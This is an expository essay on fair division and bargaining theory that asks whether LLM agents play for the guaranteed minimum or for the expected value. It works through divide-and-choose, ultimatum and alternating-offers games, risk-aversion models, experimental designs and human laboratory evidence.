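# Do language model agents play for the guaranteed minimum or the expected value in fair division and bargaining?

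## The three games and the players they assume

Fair division is the study of how to split something among people who value its parts differently. Bargaining theory studies situations where two parties would both gain from a deal but disagree about its terms. Researchers have designed procedures for both, and the procedures' guarantees often depend on an assumption about how the participants choose. Some procedures assume maximin players, who protect themselves against the worst that could happen, and others assume expected-value players, who go for the highest average payoff.

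Suppose a sister and a brother inherit a plot of land, and the sister lets an AI agent handle her side of the division. They use divide-and-choose, the procedure Abraham and Lot use to divide Canaan in the Book of Genesis. Walsh (2020), in *Fair Division*, writes that, "assuming risk averse agents", this procedure gives envy-free results, meaning that neither person would rather have the other's share. If the sister's agent gambles, she can end up preferring her brother's share. Similarly, when a seller lets an agent haggle over a car, the accuracy of any forecast of what the agent will accept depends on the guess about how it bargains.

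A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player, in money or in points. A belief is a player's estimate of what the other player wants or will do. Players need beliefs because valuations are often private. The sister knows what the vineyard on the plot is worth to her, but can only guess what it is worth to her brother. An outside option is what a player gets if there is no agreement, so a seller with a standing offer of $6,000 from a dealer has an outside option of $6,000. Two players are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing only their own plan.

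### Divide-and-choose

One player, the divider, cuts the good into two pieces. The other, the chooser, takes whichever piece he prefers, and the divider keeps what is left. The usual advice to the divider is to cut two pieces he values equally, but the rules allow any cut.

Suppose the plot is half vineyard and half pasture, and each sibling has 100 points to spread over it. The sister, who divides, gives the vineyard 80 points and the pasture 20. Her brother gives each 50. If she places the fence so that each side has half the vineyard and half the pasture, she gets 50 points whichever side he picks. Those 50 points are her security level, the least she can get from that division.

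Now suppose she knows his values. She can run the fence just inside the edge of the vineyard, so that the pasture side gains a strip of vines worth 1 point to him and 1.6 points to her. That side is now worth 51 points to him and the other 49, so he takes the pasture. She keeps 78.4 points instead of 50. She can get as close to 80 as she likes by making the strip thinner, while he gets barely more than half by his own valuation.

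*An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) describes the general case. In equilibrium the divider cuts two pieces that the chooser values equally, and the chooser, being indifferent, takes the one the divider wants less. The chooser then gets exactly half by his own valuation, and the divider generally gets more than half by hers. When the divider follows the advice instead, these positions are reversed and she gets exactly half. The equilibrium outcome is still envy-free and gives each player at least half by their own valuation. Exploitation in this game means that one player takes all the extra value created by their different tastes.

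All of this requires a divider who knows the chooser's values. Brânzei and colleagues assume full knowledge on both sides, and defend the assumption partly by arguing that agents can learn a great deal about each other from historical data. A sister may know her brother that well, but an agent that has only the rules and a paragraph of instructions does not, so cutting along the vineyard's edge is risky for such a divider. If the brother turns out to want vines too, she is left with pasture worth 20. The chooser never faces this problem, because he moves last and sees both pieces. The assumption about player type therefore matters mainly for the divider, who puts only her own half at risk if she is incautious.

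### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, the good is a sum of money, so the players can't value its parts differently. The proposer offers a split and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first experiment on the game. In the formal version given in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), the proposer picks shares x and y that add up to the pie p, the responder sets δ to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), and the payoffs are δx and δy. The size of the pie is constant, so money is wasted only if the responder rejects.

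When $100 is split in whole dollars, a responder who cares only about her own money accepts an offer of $1, because rejecting it leaves her with $0. She is indifferent to an offer of $0. A proposer who foresees this offers either $1 or nothing. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, show that these are the only two predictions when the money comes in indivisible units, and that an offer of zero is the only prediction when the money is perfectly divisible.

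This game has many Nash equilibria. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything below $40 and the proposer offers $40. Neither gains by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the same reasoning supports any other split of the $100. Textbooks discard these equilibria because the responder's threat is not credible. If she were offered $30, rejecting it would cost her $30. A stricter notion, subgame perfect equilibrium, rules out such threats by requiring every plan to be optimal at each point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when the players follow their plans. It predicts the near-zero offer.

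That prediction therefore assumes that the responder cares only about her own payoff, which Güth and Kocher call material opportunism, and that the proposer is confident of this. If he doubts it, he no longer knows her acceptance threshold (the smallest offer she would take), and a low offer risks leaving him with nothing. Caution then favors a higher offer and greed a lower one, so the offer can indicate what type of player he is.

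### Alternating-offers bargaining

Real negotiations allow counteroffers. In the standard model, player 1 proposes a split. Player 2 accepts, or rejects and makes her own proposal in the next round, and so on in turn. Waiting is costly: a dollar agreed one round later is worth only δ dollars today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and a patient player has a δ close to 1. (This δ has nothing to do with the accept-or-reject δ above. Economists simply like the letter.)

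Güth and Kocher recount a two-round experiment, published by Binmore and colleagues in 1985, in which the pie shrinks to a quarter of its size after a rejection. If the pie starts at $100, $25 remains in the second round. Player 2 would then make the final take-it-or-leave-it offer, so she could claim practically all of that $25. Player 1 should therefore offer her $25 at once and keep $75. Reasoning from the end of the game back to the start is called backward induction.

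With no last round there is no end to start from, but the logic carries over. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed bargaining of this kind, and Osborne and Rubinstein give the solution with discounting. Let x be the share that whoever is proposing can get. A responder who waits one round becomes the proposer and gets x, which is worth δx today, so the current proposer must offer her δx and no more. The two shares add up to one:

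$$x + \delta x = 1, \qquad x = \frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

The responder gets δ/(1+δ). For the car, suppose the seller can get $6,000 from the dealer and the buyer can get an equivalent car elsewhere for $7,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $1,000 gap is the surplus they bargain over. If δ is 0.9 for both and the buyer makes the first offer, he offers $6,474 and the seller accepts immediately. The buyer gets about $526 of the surplus and the seller about $474. At δ = 0.99 the shares are $502.50 and $497.50, so two patient bargainers agree in the first round on an almost equal split. When the players' patience differs, the more patient one does better. With δ at 0.9 for the buyer and 0.8 for the seller, the buyer's share rises to about $714.

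The prediction is sensitive to the rules. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if there is a fixed last round and players lose nothing by waiting, whoever makes the last proposal gets everything. Rubinstein shows that if each round costs a fixed fee instead of a percentage, and the first proposer's fee is lower, the first proposer gets everything. An even split between two agents therefore supports the theory only under rules that predict an even split. The model also assumes that both sides know the surplus and each other's patience. When people haggle over a car, the seller does not know the buyer's $7,000, and holding out for a better price risks losing the sale.

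### When the player is a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly drawing a word, or a fragment of one, from a probability distribution and appending it to the input until it draws an end marker. *An LLM agent* here means such a model together with a text that gives it a role, rules and a goal, and software that reads its reply and carries it out as a move. The text usually consists of a system prompt with standing instructions ("you are the proposer", perhaps with an age or an occupation), followed by a message that describes the situation. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a similar prompt for studies that use models in place of human participants, which specifies a person, a situation and the questions to answer.

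Another setting, the sampling temperature, controls how random the model's output is. Near zero, the model almost always produces its most probable continuation, while at 1 it samples from the unadjusted probabilities it learned in training. Researchers have not agreed on a value. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve published studies. For OpenAI's GPT models, three used a temperature of 0, five used 1, one used 0.7 and two tried several values.

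Their own ultimatum experiment is fairly typical of this kind of work. They tested four models released between mid-2024 and early 2025, with no persona in the baseline condition. Each model played proposer by naming a split and, separately, played responder by naming the lowest proposal it would accept. The team discarded invalid replies and continued until it had 100 valid ones per role. Frequent refusals to play are also evidence about how a model behaves, but only four of the twelve studies in the review reported how many replies they discarded. In a game with several rounds, the software also has to resend the earlier offers to the model each time, because the model otherwise has no record of them.

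The money is nearly always imaginary. In the review by Wang and colleagues, four studies included a payment rule in the prompt, six did not, and two included one for only some tasks. Either way, nobody pays the model. Calling an LLM agent a maximin player therefore describes the pattern in its moves and doesn't imply that it wants to be safe. The stakes are real for the sister, but they affect the agent's play only through what she or the software puts into the text.

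The wording of the prompt therefore affects what the experiment measures. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes a dilemma that is especially difficult in these games. If the prompt leaves the task vague, a model may calculate expected values when the researcher wanted to measure its risk aversion (its preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average). If the prompt is too explicit, the experiment measures whether the model follows instructions. Even a common instruction such as "Maximise your earnings" partly tells the agent which type of player to be.

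A hundred runs of one model all sample a single system with the same parameters and training, unlike a hundred human responders, who have different histories. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it pseudoreplication to analyse such runs as if they were independent participants, and compares them to forty observations from one person reading forty sentences. Running four models 100 times each produces 400 data points, but the sample size for a claim about language models in general is four.

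More runs give a better estimate of how one version of one model responds to one prompt at one temperature. If an agent makes the safe cut in 70 runs out of 100, the natural reading is that it has a probability of about 0.7 of doing so under those conditions, not that 70% of a population is cautious. Even that estimate can go out of date because providers sometimes change the model behind a product name without notice, so Lin wants researchers to record the exact version and the date.

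We need evidence on three questions. The first is which player type, if either, fits the moves that LLM agents make. Only choices where the safe move differs from the move with the higher average payoff can settle this. The second is how stable the fit is when the wording, the role or the game changes. A type that holds under only one prompt is of little use to someone designing rules for agents whose prompts she will never see. The third is how closely the agents' choices resemble those of people, in their spread as well as their average. Much of what designers know about behaviour in these games comes from human players, and they want to know how much of it applies to LLM agents.

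## Maximin, expected value, and what is easily mistaken for either

Let x(a, s) be the payoff from move a when the other players do s. The security level of a is the smallest x(a, s) over every s that the rules allow, and a maximin player picks the move for which it is highest:

$$\max_a \min_s x(a,s)$$

An expected-value player also needs a belief q(s), the probability she gives to each thing the others might do. She picks the move with the highest average payoff under that belief:

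$$\max_a \sum_s q(s)\,x(a,s)$$

(The philosopher John Rawls's maximin is something else, a standard for judging allocations by how the worst-off person fares.)

Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so a maximin player doesn't change her move when she learns that the bad case is rare. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2020), in *Guarantees in Fair Division*, study the best security level that a division rule offers each participant. They observe that this level matters more to participants the more risk averse they are and the less they know about the others' preferences. A cautious move doesn't show whether risk aversion or ignorance produced it.

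A player can be risk averse without being a maximin player. Economists usually describe her with a utility function v, which converts a payoff into what it is worth to her. If v flattens out as payoffs grow, each extra point adds less than the one before, which makes her risk averse. She maximises expected utility:

$$\max_a \sum_s q(s)\,v(x(a,s))$$

If v is a straight line, this is expected value again.

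### A sure 50 or a gamble

Option A pays 50 points for sure. Option B pays 100 with probability p and 20 otherwise. Their security levels are 50 and 20, so a maximin player takes A whenever p is below 1. An expected-value player values B at 20 + 80p and prefers it to A when p is above 0.375. For a player who maximizes the expected square root of points, A is worth 7.07 and B is worth 4.47 + 5.53p, so the player switches to B at a p of about 0.47.

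At p = 0.45, B averages 56 points. An expected-value player takes B, but the square-root player, who is only mildly cautious, takes A. At p = 0.9, B averages 92, so taking A means giving up 42 points on average to avoid a one-in-ten chance of ending up 30 points worse off. Choosing A there is strong evidence of a maximin player. An experiment that offers only p = 0.45 can't distinguish mild caution from maximin, no matter how often the researcher repeats it.

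Occasional mistakes also matter less at p = 0.9. Suppose an expected-value player errs at random, and her log odds of picking B are proportional to B's lead in average payoff. If she takes A in 30% of runs at p = 0.45, where B leads by 6 points, she takes it in about 0.3% of runs at p = 0.9.

### Maximin as the limit of risk aversion

Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, use a measure that covers the whole range from expected value to maximin with one number, ρ:

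$$M_\rho[X] = -\frac{1}{\rho}\ln E\left[e^{-\rho X}\right]$$

X is the uncertain payoff, E stands for the average, and M is the sure amount that the player finds exactly as good as the gamble. When ρ is close to zero, M is close to the ordinary average. A larger ρ gives bad payoffs more weight. For option B the formula works out as

$$M_\rho[B] = 20 - \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\left(1-p+p\,e^{-80\rho}\right)$$

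As ρ grows, the term with e shrinks to nothing and the logarithm settles at ln(1 − p). Dividing that fixed number by an ever larger ρ leaves zero, so M falls to 20, B's worst payoff. The player takes B only if

$$p > \frac{1-e^{-30\rho}}{1-e^{-80\rho}}$$

| Risk aversion ρ (per point) | Probability of 100 above which the player takes B |
|---|---|
| close to 0 (expected value) | 0.375 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 |
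| 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| towards infinity (maximin) | towards 1 |

These thresholds indicate roughly how cautious a player who takes A must be. A player who is just indifferent at p = 0.45 has a ρ of about 0.008 and would accept a sure 40 points in place of a coin flip between 100 points and nothing. A player who is just indifferent at p = 0.9 has a ρ of about 0.076 and would accept 9 points in place of the same coin flip. Someone that cautious isn't strictly a maximin player, but at these stakes a designer would rarely notice the difference.

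Brice and colleagues also explain why neither extreme is foolish, using a choice between a sure $1 and a 1-in-40 chance of $40, which have the same average payoff. Someone who will face the choice many times can go by the average, because luck evens out. But if they play only once and urgently need a dollar, they have a reason to take the sure $1. The paper's "extreme pessimist" takes the sure $1 however large the prize becomes.

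The limit differs from maximin in which outcomes it includes. *Finding equilibria* and the later *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) both define the extreme pessimist by the worst payoff that has a positive probability, whereas a security level covers everything the rules allow. If the sister dividing the inherited plot is an extreme pessimist but is certain that her brother will take the pasture, she can run the fence along the vineyard's edge, because she sees no chance that he will take the vineyard. A maximin player can't, because the rules allow him to take it.

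A player can also behave like a maximin player when v is linear, if she weights the probabilities differently. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, builds on a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which a function R converts the chance of doing better into a decision weight. Option B pays at least 20 and, with probability p, 80 more, so its value is 20 + 80R(p). If R(p) is p², the player takes B only if p is above 0.61. If R(p) is close to zero for every p below 1, she behaves like a maximin player.

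Plain maximin ranks a sure 20 and option B equally, although B never pays less and may pay 100. Easwaran's version gives the worst outcome infinite weight but breaks the tie in favor of B. Such ties are common in games. In the ultimatum game, for example, the responder may reject any offer, so every offer has a security level of zero for the proposer, and plain maximin ranks them all equally.

### Four other reasons to take the safe option

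Now suppose that the agent isn't told p. It knows only that an urn holds 100 balls and that between 30 and 70 of them are red. Option A pays 50, while option B pays 100 if a red ball is drawn and 20 otherwise. A second player gets the rest of the 100 points, which is 50 under A and either 0 or 80 under B. If an LLM agent takes A, maximin explains the choice, but so do four other things.

**Pessimistic beliefs.** An expected-value player who guesses that 30 balls are red values B at 44 points and chooses A. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) shows how much such guesses can matter in the ultimatum game. Castillo, Cross and Freer treat an offer in this game as a lottery between the proposed split and nothing, and the proposer has to estimate the odds. A proposer with $100 who cares only about his own money does best to offer $25 if he thinks the chance of acceptance rises steadily from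 one half at an offer of $0 to certainty at $50. If he thinks it rises steadily from zero at $0 to certainty at $100, he does best to offer $50. Manski combines three such beliefs with two goals, maximizing the proposer's own payoff and maximizing the product of both players' payoffs. Four of the six resulting proposers offer exactly half, although none of the six is a maximin player.

**Aversion to unknown probabilities.** Some players accept a gamble with known odds but avoid the same gamble when the odds are vague. In the model by Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, the player considers a set C of probability distributions and judges each move by its lowest expected utility over that set:

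$$\max_a \min_{q \in C} \sum_s q(s)\,v(x(a,s))$$

If there are 30 to 70 red balls and v is linear, B's lowest expected value is 44, so she takes A. If she learns that there are exactly 50 red balls, C contains only one distribution and B's expected value is 60, so she takes B. This rule coincides with maximin only if C contains every possible distribution, including the one in which B is certain to pay 20, though its name makes the two easy to confuse.

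**Social preference.** The agent may care what the second player gets. The standard formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players i and j with payoffs x_i and x_j, player i's utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

α measures how much she minds having less than the other player, and β how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α. They exclude β = 1 because she would then throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead. They put no upper limit on α. A player with an α of 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to cost the other player $1.25.

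In the ultimatum game, a responder with this utility function rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 20% of the pie if α is 1/3 and 30% if α is 0.75. A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half even when he knows that the responder would accept much less. He faces no risk of rejection either way, so caution doesn't explain his offer.

In the urn example, let α and β both be 0.5. The outcome with 100 for her and 0 for the other player is worth 50 to her, and the outcome with 20 for her and 80 for the other is worth −10. No gamble between those two beats the 50 she gets from A, so she takes A at p = 0.9 and at every other p below 1, just as a maximin player does. Choosing A at p = 0.9 is therefore strong evidence of maximin play only if the choice affects nobody else.

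Regardless of the payoffs, a model may give a memorised or default answer, such as "take the sure 50" or "split it evenly", because that is the usual reply to similar questions in its training data.

Small changes to the example distinguish between all five explanations. The table below assumes that the pessimist guesses 30 red balls when the number is uncertain and that the inequality-averse player guesses 50.

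| Version of the choice | Maximin | Pessimistic belief | Aversion to unknown odds | Inequality aversion | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 30 to 70 red, second player gets the rest | A | A | A | A | A |
| Exactly 90 red, no second player | A | B | B | B | A |
| Exactly 90 red, second player gets the rest | A | B | B | A | A |
| 30 to 70 red, B pays 100 if the ball is *not* red, no second player | A | B | A | B | A |
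| 30 to 70 red, B pays 100 or 60, no second player | B | B | B | B | A |

Reversing the winning colour separates the pessimist from the player who dislikes unknown odds. A pessimist who believes that only 30 balls are red must also believe that 70 are not, so she should gladly bet on the other colour. A player who dislikes unknown odds will dislike both bets equally, because the odds are just as unknown for either colour. Raising B's lower payoff to 60 makes B better even in the worst case, so a player who still rejects B is answering by default.

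The inherited plot allows a similar check. A fence along the boundary between vineyard and pasture leaves the sister with a security level of only 20, although the split looks even because the two pieces have equal area.

### Measuring beliefs as well as choices

The table applies only if an agent accepts the numbers in its prompt. Bargaining games usually don't supply such numbers, because nobody knows what the other side will accept. Researchers who study people have therefore started asking them what they expect the other side to do. Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, combined ultimatum-game choices from a large representative sample of the Dutch population with the proposers' own estimates of how responders would react. Measuring these beliefs separately let them estimate how much people dislike getting less than the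 other player. They found that this dislike grows with the gap but at a decreasing rate, while in Fehr and Schmidt's formula it grows linearly.

*Actions and Beliefs*, also based on a large Dutch sample, adds a dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other can't refuse, so beliefs about rejection play no role. A maximin player keeps everything, while a player who offers half out of fairness still gives some away. Differences in the taste for equity strongly affected dictators and ultimatum responders, but affected ultimatum proposers less. So although proposers' offers are the moves that look most like generosity, they are poor evidence of social preference.

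The alternative is to assume that players' beliefs are correct. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* objects that this requires subjects to know what types of player are in the experiment, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Without the assumption, simple proposal-and-response games still put useful limits on how common each type is, but they generally don't determine the exact shares.

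The same difficulty appears with LLM agents. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) tests a statistical method on simulated choices and then applies it to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method tries to estimate an agent's beliefs, its utilities, and how reliably it picks the option with the higher expected utility. It recovered the reliability well but could hardly tell beliefs from utilities, because they affect the choice only through their product. A lower estimate of the chance of winning has nearly the same effect as a lower value placed on the prize.

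Gambles with stated probabilities should solve this problem in principle, since they leave no beliefs to estimate, but in Helzner's simulations they reduced the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1% for the same number of choices. That result depends on the particular gambles, and Helzner leaves the search for better ones to later work. Still, it suggests that fitting a model to many assorted choices is much less informative than using choices for which the rival explanations predict different things. The models in the study also bet on urns with unknown contents, but Helzner warns against reading this as a test of aversion to unknown odds, because the method assumes that agents maximise expected utility.

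A researcher can easily ask an LLM agent for its beliefs, but the answer is also generated text and may not match whatever determines the agent's move. The researcher can check by changing the stated odds and seeing whether the reported belief and the move both change accordingly.

### From a safe move to a maximin player

"The model chose the safe move, so it is a maximin player" sounds like a single step. It needs at least seven premises:

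1. The move had the highest security level of all the moves available.
2. Some other move had a higher average payoff, given what the agent believed.
3. The difference was too large for ordinary risk aversion to explain.
4. The agent was not merely avoiding unknown odds.
5. The other player's payoff didn't affect the choice.
6. The agent's own payoffs did affect the choice.
7. The agent would follow the same rule in the other situations that the label is supposed to cover.

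The rules of the game and a record of the move establish only the premise about security levels. The claim about average payoffs also requires evidence of the agent's beliefs, or a prompt that states the odds. To rule out ordinary risk aversion, the researcher has to vary p or the prizes until a moderately cautious player would switch. Unknown odds, the other player's payoff and default answers are other possible explanations, and each needs a control condition like those in the table. A single choice, even in a well-designed test, doesn't support the claim about other situations.

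Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, show that even a long series of choices can fail to reveal which decision rule a player follows. Students at the University of Arizona played 18 different two-player games, with no feedback between them. They assigned each student to one of nine decision rules, allowing for errors and assuming that the student kept the same rule throughout. The Pessimistic rule is maximin. Naïve maximises the average payoff, assuming that all the opponent's moves are equally likely, and Optimistic aims for the largest possible payoff. Naïve and Optimistic led to the same decisions in all 18 games, so choices alone could not show which of the two a student was following.

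The experimenters hid the payoffs behind boxes on a screen, and the software recorded which ones each student looked up. These records can distinguish students who make identical moves after looking at different numbers. When the estimates included them, Naïve and L2, a rule that gives the best reply to a Naïve opponent, each accounted for nearly half of the students, and Optimistic's share fell. An LLM agent normally receives all the payoffs at once in its prompt and leaves no such record, so the experimenter has to set up the games so that the choices themselves are more informative.

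### When an as-if description is enough

A designer might reply that if an agent plays as if it were a maximin player, its beliefs and preferences are irrelevant, because she only wants to know what it will do.

She is right as long as the game and the information stay the same. An agent that takes A in 98 of 100 runs with the urn will probably take it in the next run too, whichever of the five explanations is true. Some guarantees don't depend on the explanation either. Ianovski (2011), in *Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, notes that most classical division procedures rely on "extreme risk aversion", meaning that participants depart from honest play only if they can do so safely. An equal cut guarantees the divider her half whether she made it out of fear, fairness or habit.

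The reply fails when proposers get new information. The proposer described earlier offers $50 because he thinks acceptance becomes certain only at $100. If the platform then publishes figures showing that 90% of responders accept $30, he lowers his offer, because offering $30 earns him $63 on average and offering $50 can't earn him more than $50. A proposer with a β above 0.5 still offers half, and so does an agent with a memorised answer. All three made the same offers before, so a forecast based only on those offers is wrong for at least one of them. Manski argues more generally that predicting behaviour in a new setting may require knowing how people would form their expectations there.

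Classifying people as even splitters also fails to predict what they do when the game changes. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. Nine proposers made offers at the same time, and one responder could accept only the highest. After about five or six rounds, the responder was getting practically everything. Proposers in ultimatum games in the same countries had shared fairly evenly, so that classification would have wrongly predicted an even split here too. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts both outcomes. A single proposer can bring about an equal split, but one of nine competitors can't prevent inequality, so even a player who hates it does better by outbidding the rest.

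People's play can also be predictable without fitting an established type. Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle (2016), in *Who is Strategic?*, had people play guessing games and later asked them to repeat their earlier choices or give the best reply to those choices. The established types described two thirds of the people who could give the best reply. The remaining third fitted none of the types, though they understood their own play well enough to respond to it.

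## Divide-and-choose: the sure half against the gamble

The divider has only one decision to make, where to cut. Suppose the cake runs from 0 to 1, she values every part of it equally, and she cuts at some x above one half. The left piece is then worth x to her and the right piece 1 − x. Let q be the probability that the chooser takes the smaller piece, on the right. Her expected share is

$$qx + (1-q)(1-x)$$

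An equal cut gives her one half for certain. Subtracting that half leaves

$$\frac{(2x-1)(2q-1)}{2}$$

If the larger piece is worth x to the cutter, with x above one half, then whether an uneven cut beats an even one on average depends only on q, the probability that the chooser takes the smaller piece. When q is above one half, the cutter averages more than 0.5. With x = 0.7 and q = 0.8, she averages 0.62 but gets only 0.3 one time in five. An expected-value player accepts that risk, while a maximin player cuts in the middle for a guaranteed 0.5.

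The probability q depends on where the divider cuts. Let h be the chooser's half-point, where a cut would leave him indifferent between the pieces. He takes the right piece whenever h lies to the right of the cut, so q is the probability that h is greater than x. If the divider has no reason to think h is more likely to lie on one side of the middle than the other, q is at most one half for every x above one half. No off-centre cut then gives her a higher average than the middle, so the expected-value player cuts in the same place as the maximin player.

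An equal cut by a divider who knows nothing about the chooser is therefore no evidence of caution, though theorists often attribute it to risk aversion. *A Cryptographic Moving-Knife Cake-Cutting Protocol* (2012) assumes that players avoid gambling and concludes that the divider will cut in half. *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2021) bases a weakened notion of truthfulness on the same combination of risk aversion and ignorance. Symmetric ignorance is enough to explain an equal cut without risk aversion. But private valuations don't guarantee symmetry, because a divider who was told nothing can still guess that the chooser prefers one side.

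### How far off-centre a cautious divider cuts

Let the cake be worth 100 points to the divider, and suppose she moves the cut d points away from the middle. She gets 50 + d with probability q and 50 − d otherwise. Using the risk-aversion measure ρ from the previous section, she prefers this to a sure 50 if

$$q > \frac{1}{1+e^{-\rho d}}$$

For an expected-value player, ρ is zero and the threshold is one half at every d. For a more cautious player, the threshold starts at one half and rises with d. Any player with a finite ρ will therefore accept a small enough shift, as long as q stays above one half, and only the maximin player refuses every shift.

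If the divider thinks h is equally likely to be anywhere between her 50-point and 100-point marks, the best cuts are as follows.

| Divider | Points in the left piece | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 62.5 | 37.5 | 56.3 |
| Maximises the expected square root | 61 | 39 | 56.2 |
| Very cautious (ρ = 0.1) | 56 | 44 | 54.6 |
| Maximin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Even the player with a ρ of 0.1, who in the previous section wanted a 95% chance of winning before she would give up a sure 50, moves the cut by six points here. If an agent really holds a lopsided belief and still cuts exactly in the middle, that is stronger evidence of maximin play than refusing one large gamble. At q = 0.8, refusing a 20-point shift implies a ρ of at least 0.07, while refusing a 1-point shift implies a ρ of about 1.4 or more.

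The 1-point shift is worth only 0.6 points on average. An agent that favors round numbers or ignores fractions of a point would also refuse it.

### Human dividers in the laboratory

Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, had 136 people, mostly undergraduates, divide eight cakes at the University of Essex, using a different procedure for each. The first was divide-and-choose, with the participant as divider. Usable records of the cuts survive for 133 participants. The cake was a line on a screen, with the parts the participant wanted marked in green and worth 120 points in total. The chooser was a program that always took the piece it valued more, though the participants didn't know this.

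Each participant divided the same cake seven times with the same partner. They saw only their own valuation for the first five rounds, and both valuations for the last two. They also read on the screen that cutting the cake into two pieces worth 60 points each to them would guarantee them 60 points, and that any other cut might bring more or less. The even cut is the maximin choice, and a player who made it every time would score exactly 60 in each round.

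Participants averaged 68 points in round one, 82 in round five and 89 in round seven. The divider ended up with less than half in about 10% of first-round divisions and 3% of those in round seven. Since nobody could score more than 120, an average of 89 means at least 48% of participants scored above 60 in the last round. Strict maximin therefore describes at most about half of them.

The first-round average is harder to interpret because the layout of the cake favoured some gambles. Half of the participant's value lay in the first fifth of the line, and the chooser's half-point lay four fifths of the way along. A participant who cut anywhere between those two points got at least 60 points, and near the right end of that range she got all 120. An average above 60 therefore partly reflects the chooser's tastes.

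Participants may also have had a reason to move away from the equal-value cut, which left the partner four fifths of the line and so looks generous. A participant who guessed that her partner valued the whole line evenly would have put his half-point in the centre and cut just to the left of it, for about 90 points. Her belief about his half-point would have been lopsided even though nobody had told her anything about him. We can't tell from the cuts alone how many participants reasoned this way.

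Two other features made gambling more attractive. An off-centre cut in round one gave the cutter information to use in six later rounds, so even a fairly risk-averse person might have tried it. The stakes were also low, as Kyropoulou and colleagues paid out two randomly drawn rounds from the whole session at £1 per 10 points, plus a £5 fee.

People weren't good expected-value players either. In the last two rounds they could see the partner's valuation, and a cut worth 120 was available, but they averaged 87. Kyropoulou and colleagues also counted dominated cuts, which can't do better than some other cut given what the partner has already revealed. For example, a partner who took the right piece after one cut will take it again after any cut further left, which leaves the divider with a smaller piece than before. About 61% of the cuts in rounds two to seven were not dominated, and only 32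 of the 133 participants (24.1%) never made a dominated cut.

The 24.1% who passed can include both maximin players and skilled learners, because someone who made the same equal cut seven times would also pass. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of expected-value players. Some of the failures may also be more reasonable than they look, because the test assumes a partner who always takes the piece he prefers, and participants had no assurance of that.

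In the next procedure, both players marked a cut, the computer divided the cake midway between the marks, and each player got the side containing their own mark. Honest marking would have earned participants 90 points against this partner, but they averaged 81 in the first round. Kyropoulou and colleagues trace the envy in this procedure to a habit of cutting a bit further to the right, which had worked on the first cake. Many of these people were therefore willing to give up a guarantee, but they often did so by rule of thumb rather than by working out the odds.

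### Cutting for the same chooser again

Suppose a divider who values the cake evenly starts with an equal cut, and the chooser takes the right piece. The divider now knows that the chooser's half-point lies between 0.5 and 1. If she thinks every point in that range is equally likely, she has the same belief as in the table above. An expected-value player then moves her next cut to the right, while a maximin player stays at 0.5. Repeated play can therefore distinguish the two types of player even when nobody states any odds.

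Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024) show in *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* that a divider can find a chooser's half-point by binary search if he takes his favourite piece every time. Each cut halves the range of possible positions. If his half-point is at 0.79, he takes the right piece when she cuts at 0.5 and 0.75, the left piece at 0.875 and 0.8125, and the right piece again at about 0.781. After these five rounds she knows that his half-point is between 0.781 and 0.8125, and from then on she can keep the left 0.781 of the cake every time.

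In the five rounds of the search she gets 0.5, 0.75, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.781, a total of 2.34, while five equal cuts would have brought 2.5. She makes up the loss in round six. Over seven rounds, the length of the Essex experiment, she collects 3.91 instead of 3.5. A more timid divider could move the cut to the right in steps of 0.05 until the chooser switches sides. She would have only one bad round, at 0.8, and collect 3.95 over the seven. A strict maximin player wouldn't take even these small steps, since each one puts part of her sure half at risk.

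Brânzei and colleagues measure how far the divider's total earnings fall short of what she could have earned if she had known the half-point. Against a chooser who always takes his favourite piece, this shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it.

The chooser can hide his half-point by sometimes taking the piece he likes less, but a little of this deception only slows the divider down. If his total loss grows like the square root of the number of rounds, she can hold her shortfall to about the three-quarter power of that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 rounds those powers are 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants, so she can lose far more than he does, but she still gets close to her best average in the long run.

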